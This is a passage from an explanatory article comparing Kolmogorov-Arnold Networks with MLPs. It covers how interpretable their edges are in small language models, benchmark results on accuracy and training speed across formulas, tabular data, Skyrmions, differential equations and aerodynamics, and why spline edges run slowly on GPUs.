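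They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and traced the resulting features back to the polynomials. In a case study, they identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment and proposed editing them to change the model's outputs. This goes further than cataloguing shapes because it starts from features a reader can recognise in the text. But those features come from the autoencoder, which also works on MLPs. The KAN contributes the last step, which links a feature to an exact function that a person can edit. To show that this step helps, researchers would need to compare edits to the chosen polynomials with edits to random ones and with edits to MLP neurons that use the same kind of features.

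No larger edge-by-edge audit of a language model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Alves's slides describe a full study at the size of GPT-2 as infeasible. With the same design, a model with 12 layers of width 768 would have about 7.1 million edges. That is far too many for a person to read, but a computer could calculate the summary scores. Storing every curve at 200 points each would take 1.4 billion numbers, or under six gigabytes at ordinary precision. Training a good spline KAN of that size may be the harder problem, because the small model trained badly with the finest grid.

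Researchers can already study the small models further. ACS-USP, the University of São Paulo group where Alves works, provides the trained networks from 128 runs in its *KAN-LM Study* (2026), including the grid sweep and the BabyLM models. The slides list two of the missing experiments as future work: finding which edges drive fish-related behaviour rather than general language, and mapping how edges respond to particular tokens.

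The BabyLM models would suit a direct comparison. Researchers could choose one kind of sentence pair, rank the KAN's edges and the MLP's neurons by their effect on it, and count how many of each they have to remove before accuracy on those pairs falls to chance. They would also need to check how much the removals affect other kinds of sentence. The spline KAN scores 59% on BLiMP, only nine points above chance, so they would first have to find a grammatical rule that it has learned.

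## What readable edges cost in accuracy and speed

In the language-model tests, spline KANs predicted slightly worse than MLPs and took about twice as long to train. Results outside language modelling conflict, largely because some researchers compare networks with equal parameter counts, while others equalize arithmetic, training time or tuning effort.

### What an equal comparison means

An MLP with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 8 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 = 1,312 weights and 65 biases, or 1,377 parameters. A KAN of the same shape, with cubic splines and a grid size of 5, has ten parameters on each edge and therefore 13,120 in total. To roughly match the MLP's total, the KAN's hidden layers have to shrink from 32 nodes to eight, which leaves 136 edges and 1,360 parameters.

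Matching the networks by arithmetic puts the KAN at a greater disadvantage. By the formula that Yu and colleagues derived for the original software, a KAN edge with these settings takes 262 additions and multiplications, while an MLP weight takes two. Leaving aside the fixed nonlinear functions, the MLP's 1,312 weights need 2,624 operations per example, and the smaller KAN's 136 edges need 35,632. A KAN limited to the MLP's arithmetic could have only ten edges.

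### Where KANs lead and where they trail

Yu and colleagues (2024) compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of parameters and with equal amounts of arithmetic. KANs had lower error on seven of eight mathematical formulas when parameters were equal, but on only two when arithmetic was equal, with MLPs ahead on one and the other five roughly even. MLPs did better on six of eight tabular datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text-classification datasets. The winner on the other text dataset depended on whether parameters or arithmetic was held equal.

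With learned splines in place of its fixed nonlinear function, the MLP matched or beat the KAN on every formula. On four of the image and tabular datasets, it made little difference whether each edge or each node had its own spline. This suggests that the KAN's advantage on formulas comes from having learnable splines. Putting a separate one on every edge, which is what makes a KAN inspectable, seems to add little accuracy.

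They also tested forgetting on a more realistic task than the five-peak example. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in three groups, one after another. At the end, the KANs got none of the digits in the first two groups right, while an MLP with about 400,000 parameters still got 74% of the first group and 65% of the second right.

Results on tabular data are less settled. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues, 2024) compared KANs and MLPs with matched parameter counts on nine datasets, and the KAN was more accurate on eight. Five of those leads were smaller than a quarter of a percentage point. The largest was in recognising poker hands, where the KAN scored 99.9% and the MLP 92.4%. The KAN took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to train. Both networks made only ten passes through the data, which favours whichever learns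 more per pass. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) also found KANs more accurate on nine of 12 datasets, but that count doesn't show how large the differences were.

Hou, Ji and colleagues concluded in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment last revised in September 2025, that KANs beat MLPs only at recovering formulas and run 1.36 to 100 times slower. Like Yu and colleagues, they attribute most of the KAN's advantages to splines.

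#### One benchmark, four answers

Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*. They trained networks to represent Skyrmions, stable lumps in a field that physicists use to model atomic nuclei. Training searches for the field with the lowest energy, so a lower energy means a better answer. The table shows, in millionths, how far each network's average energy was above 2.35697, the lowest value they found for a Skyrmion made of two lumps. Tanh and GELU are two choices for the MLP's fixed nonlinear function.

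| What was held equal | KAN | MLP with tanh | MLP with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps and learning rate | 83 | 969 | 227 |
| Training steps, with the learning rate tuned for each network | 27 | 457 | 78 |
| 30 seconds of training | 249 | 841 | 150 |
| 120 seconds of training | 58 | 143 | 19 |

At the default learning rate, the KAN's excess energy is nearly 12 times lower than that of a tanh MLP. Switching the MLP's activation to GELU removes most of that gap. The KAN still has a small lead at equal training steps, but each of its steps takes longer. After 30 seconds of training the GELU network is ahead, and after 120 seconds the difference is too small to be conclusive.

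Time mattered more on a harder problem with four lumps. In 20,000 training steps, a KAN came within 1% of the reference energy in 11 of 20 runs, and an MLP with GELU activations did so in 10. Those steps took the KAN about 660 seconds and the MLP about 160. All 20 MLP runs reached that accuracy when given 660 seconds, but three KAN runs did when Hashimoto and colleagues limited them to 160.

The KAN was still less sensitive to default settings, and between about 400 and 10,000 parameters, it generally needed fewer parameters for the same accuracy.

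#### Differential equations

In *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah trained networks to satisfy five differential equations. The order of an equation is the highest derivative it contains. The table gives the median relative error over 15 runs, in millionths.

| Equation | Order | MLP | Spline KAN | Chebyshev KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth | 1 | 330 | 58 | 32 |
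| Singular initial-value problem | 2 | 78 | 18 | 36 |
| Singular boundary-value problem | 2 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| Falkner–Skan (air flow over a wedge) | 3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Fourth-order problem | 4 | 9.0 | 260 | 19 |

KANs lead clearly on the first three equations, roughly tie on the fourth and trail on the fifth. Eight of the 150 KAN runs, all on the last two equations, failed to fit the solution, while all 75 MLP runs succeeded. High-order derivatives are difficult for splines because halving the width of the grid intervals makes the fourth derivative of each hump 16 times larger. Small changes in the coefficients can then cause large errors in the equation.

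The KANs had 80 to 245 parameters and the MLP had 8,513, but MLPs with 53 to 169 parameters did about as well as the large one or better on four of the five equations. Unlike the MLP, the spline KAN has a grid that can be refined after training. The researchers added grid points while keeping all the old ones, so the function stayed exactly the same, and then trained further. This cut the error by a factor of 326 on the logistic equation but didn't help on the fourth-order problem.

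#### Air pressure on a wing

*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* compares networks that predict the pressure at points along a wing section. The KAN had an average absolute error of 0.0137 with 6,875 parameters, and the MLP had 0.0085 with 725,249. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, had the lowest error, 0.0065. When the researchers shrank the MLP to about the KAN's size, it usually did slightly worse than the KAN.

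The KAN's main drawback was how much tuning it needed. The researchers tried 2,472 combinations of settings, and only 312 trained successfully. Most of the failures happened because the gradients grew out of control. The researchers took the MLP's settings from an earlier study. With good settings, the KAN learned quickly, and its error levelled off after about 50 passes through the data.

### Why spline edges run slowly

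Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest at multiplying large matrices. An MLP layer is one such multiplication followed by a simple function. A spline layer must first compute the height of each hump at each input value, usually by building cubic humps from quadratic ones, and those from straight-line pieces. This takes many small operations. Hashimoto and colleagues found that with the original KAN software, the computer spent most of each training step sending these operations to the GPU.

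Much of the arithmetic is also unnecessary. At grid size 50, an edge has 53 cubic humps, but only four are above zero at any input. Which four depends on the input, and GPUs often run faster calculating every hump than looking up the right ones. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out that when every hump is calculated, the usual formula gives 1,563 operations for a single spline. A chip designed for KANs could calculate only the four active humps, so its arithmetic would not grow with the grid size.

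Better code can also reduce computation on ordinary hardware. The height of a hump depends on the incoming value and the grid, so if all the edges leaving a node share a grid, the software can calculate the heights once and reuse them. With eight humps and a SiLU term, each edge then needs about nine multiplications and nine additions instead of 262 operations.

Hashimoto and colleagues wrote their own KAN code, which ran 3 to 24 times faster than the original software, and they cite another rewrite that was 67 to 85 times faster. Reported slowdowns therefore depend heavily on the code. Even with the faster code, the KAN took about four times as long as the MLP per training step in the four-lump experiment.

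### What the faster variants share

Some fast KANs share only the basic shapes that make up their curves. Khalid and colleagues explain that if all the Gaussian bumps have the same width and fixed positions, a network can calculate them once and reuse them, while each edge keeps its own weights. Each edge therefore still has its own function to plot or delete. The same is true of KANs built from Chebyshev polynomials or sines and cosines. In the differential-equation study, the Chebyshev KAN trained 1.3 to 1.7 times faster than the much larger MLP.

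These variants lose some of the local control that splines offer. Changing one coefficient of a Chebyshev polynomial or a sine wave alters the curve almost everywhere, so a person can't easily correct one stretch of it. Gaussian bumps fade with distance, so they keep most of that control.

Other variants share the functions themselves. The grouped polynomial model and GR-KAN from the previous section use one function for each group of values. The spline MLPs that Yu and colleagues tested can use one function per node. If the function comes before the weights, the edges leaving a node carry the same curve, scaled by different weights. If it comes after them, its horizontal axis is a weighted sum of many inputs, as in an ordinary neuron. Both arrangements leave fewer curves to read, but a person can no longer reshape the connection between one input and one node without affecting others.

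### Two separate trade-offs

The benchmarks above compare KANs with MLPs, but most of their KANs were not pruned to make them easier to read. Studies of pruning usually compare small KANs with larger ones. For example, Bagrow and Bongard removed most of the edges from the concrete-strength KAN described earlier without losing accuracy. They didn't train an MLP on the same data, so their result doesn't show whether an MLP would have predicted better.

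To measure accuracy against size, Bagrow and Bongard trained KANs with penalties of different strengths and recorded the error, the number of edges and the number of nested steps. They scored each method by the share of possible outcomes that its best networks beat on all three measures, scaled so that the best method on each problem scored 1. Closing unneeded edges scored 0.12 on average, choosing the number of layers scored 0.72, and doing both scored 0.98. The first score is low partly because closing edges alone doesn't reduce the number of nested steps, which is one of the three measures. On the concrete data, stronger penalties gave very small networks that were slightly less accurate than the full KAN.

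Edge counts and formula complexity scores measure readability only indirectly. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) accepted a formula for an edge if it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, a cutoff it described as the best compromise between interpretability and reliability. A formula that meets this cutoff may be easy to read but still differ noticeably from what the network computes, because its typical error can be almost a third of the curve's standard deviation.

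Seow's study of catastrophe bonds, described earlier, is a rare case where both losses in accuracy can be compared on the same data. Moving from the MLP to the KAN added 0.025 percentage points to the average pricing error, and turning the KAN into a readable formula added another 0.080.

### The case for small scientific problems

Liu and colleagues acknowledged in the original KAN paper that KANs were usually ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters, which they called an engineering problem. They recommended MLPs to anyone who needs fast training and suggested trying KANs on small scientific problems, where accuracy or interpretability matters more than speed. *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs* also found KANs promising on small problems, but they needed more computation and were less accurate on larger, real-world tasks.

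The benchmarks mostly support this defence on speed. A full Skyrmion run took about 12 minutes with a KAN and three with an MLP, and few physicists would mind the extra time if they learned something from the KAN. The faster rewrites also suggest that much of the original slowdown was an engineering problem. On small problems, KANs are often about as accurate as MLPs and sometimes more accurate.

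But a network small enough to train quickly may still be too large to read. The Skyrmion KAN with 7,920 parameters has 880 curves, and the wing-pressure KAN has more than 700. The spline KANs for differential equations have only ten, which a person can easily study. However, each of those equations has a solution with one input and one output, so anyone can plot the whole solution, whichever network produced it.

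The Skyrmion benchmark can't show whether readable edges would justify the extra time. Hashimoto and colleagues note that nobody knows an exact formula for a Skyrmion in this model, so there is no known answer to compare a KAN's curves with. The case for accepting the extra time is most convincing for problems with several inputs that a few dozen curves or fewer can solve. Even there, finding settings that work and interpreting the curves may be a greater burden than the computing.
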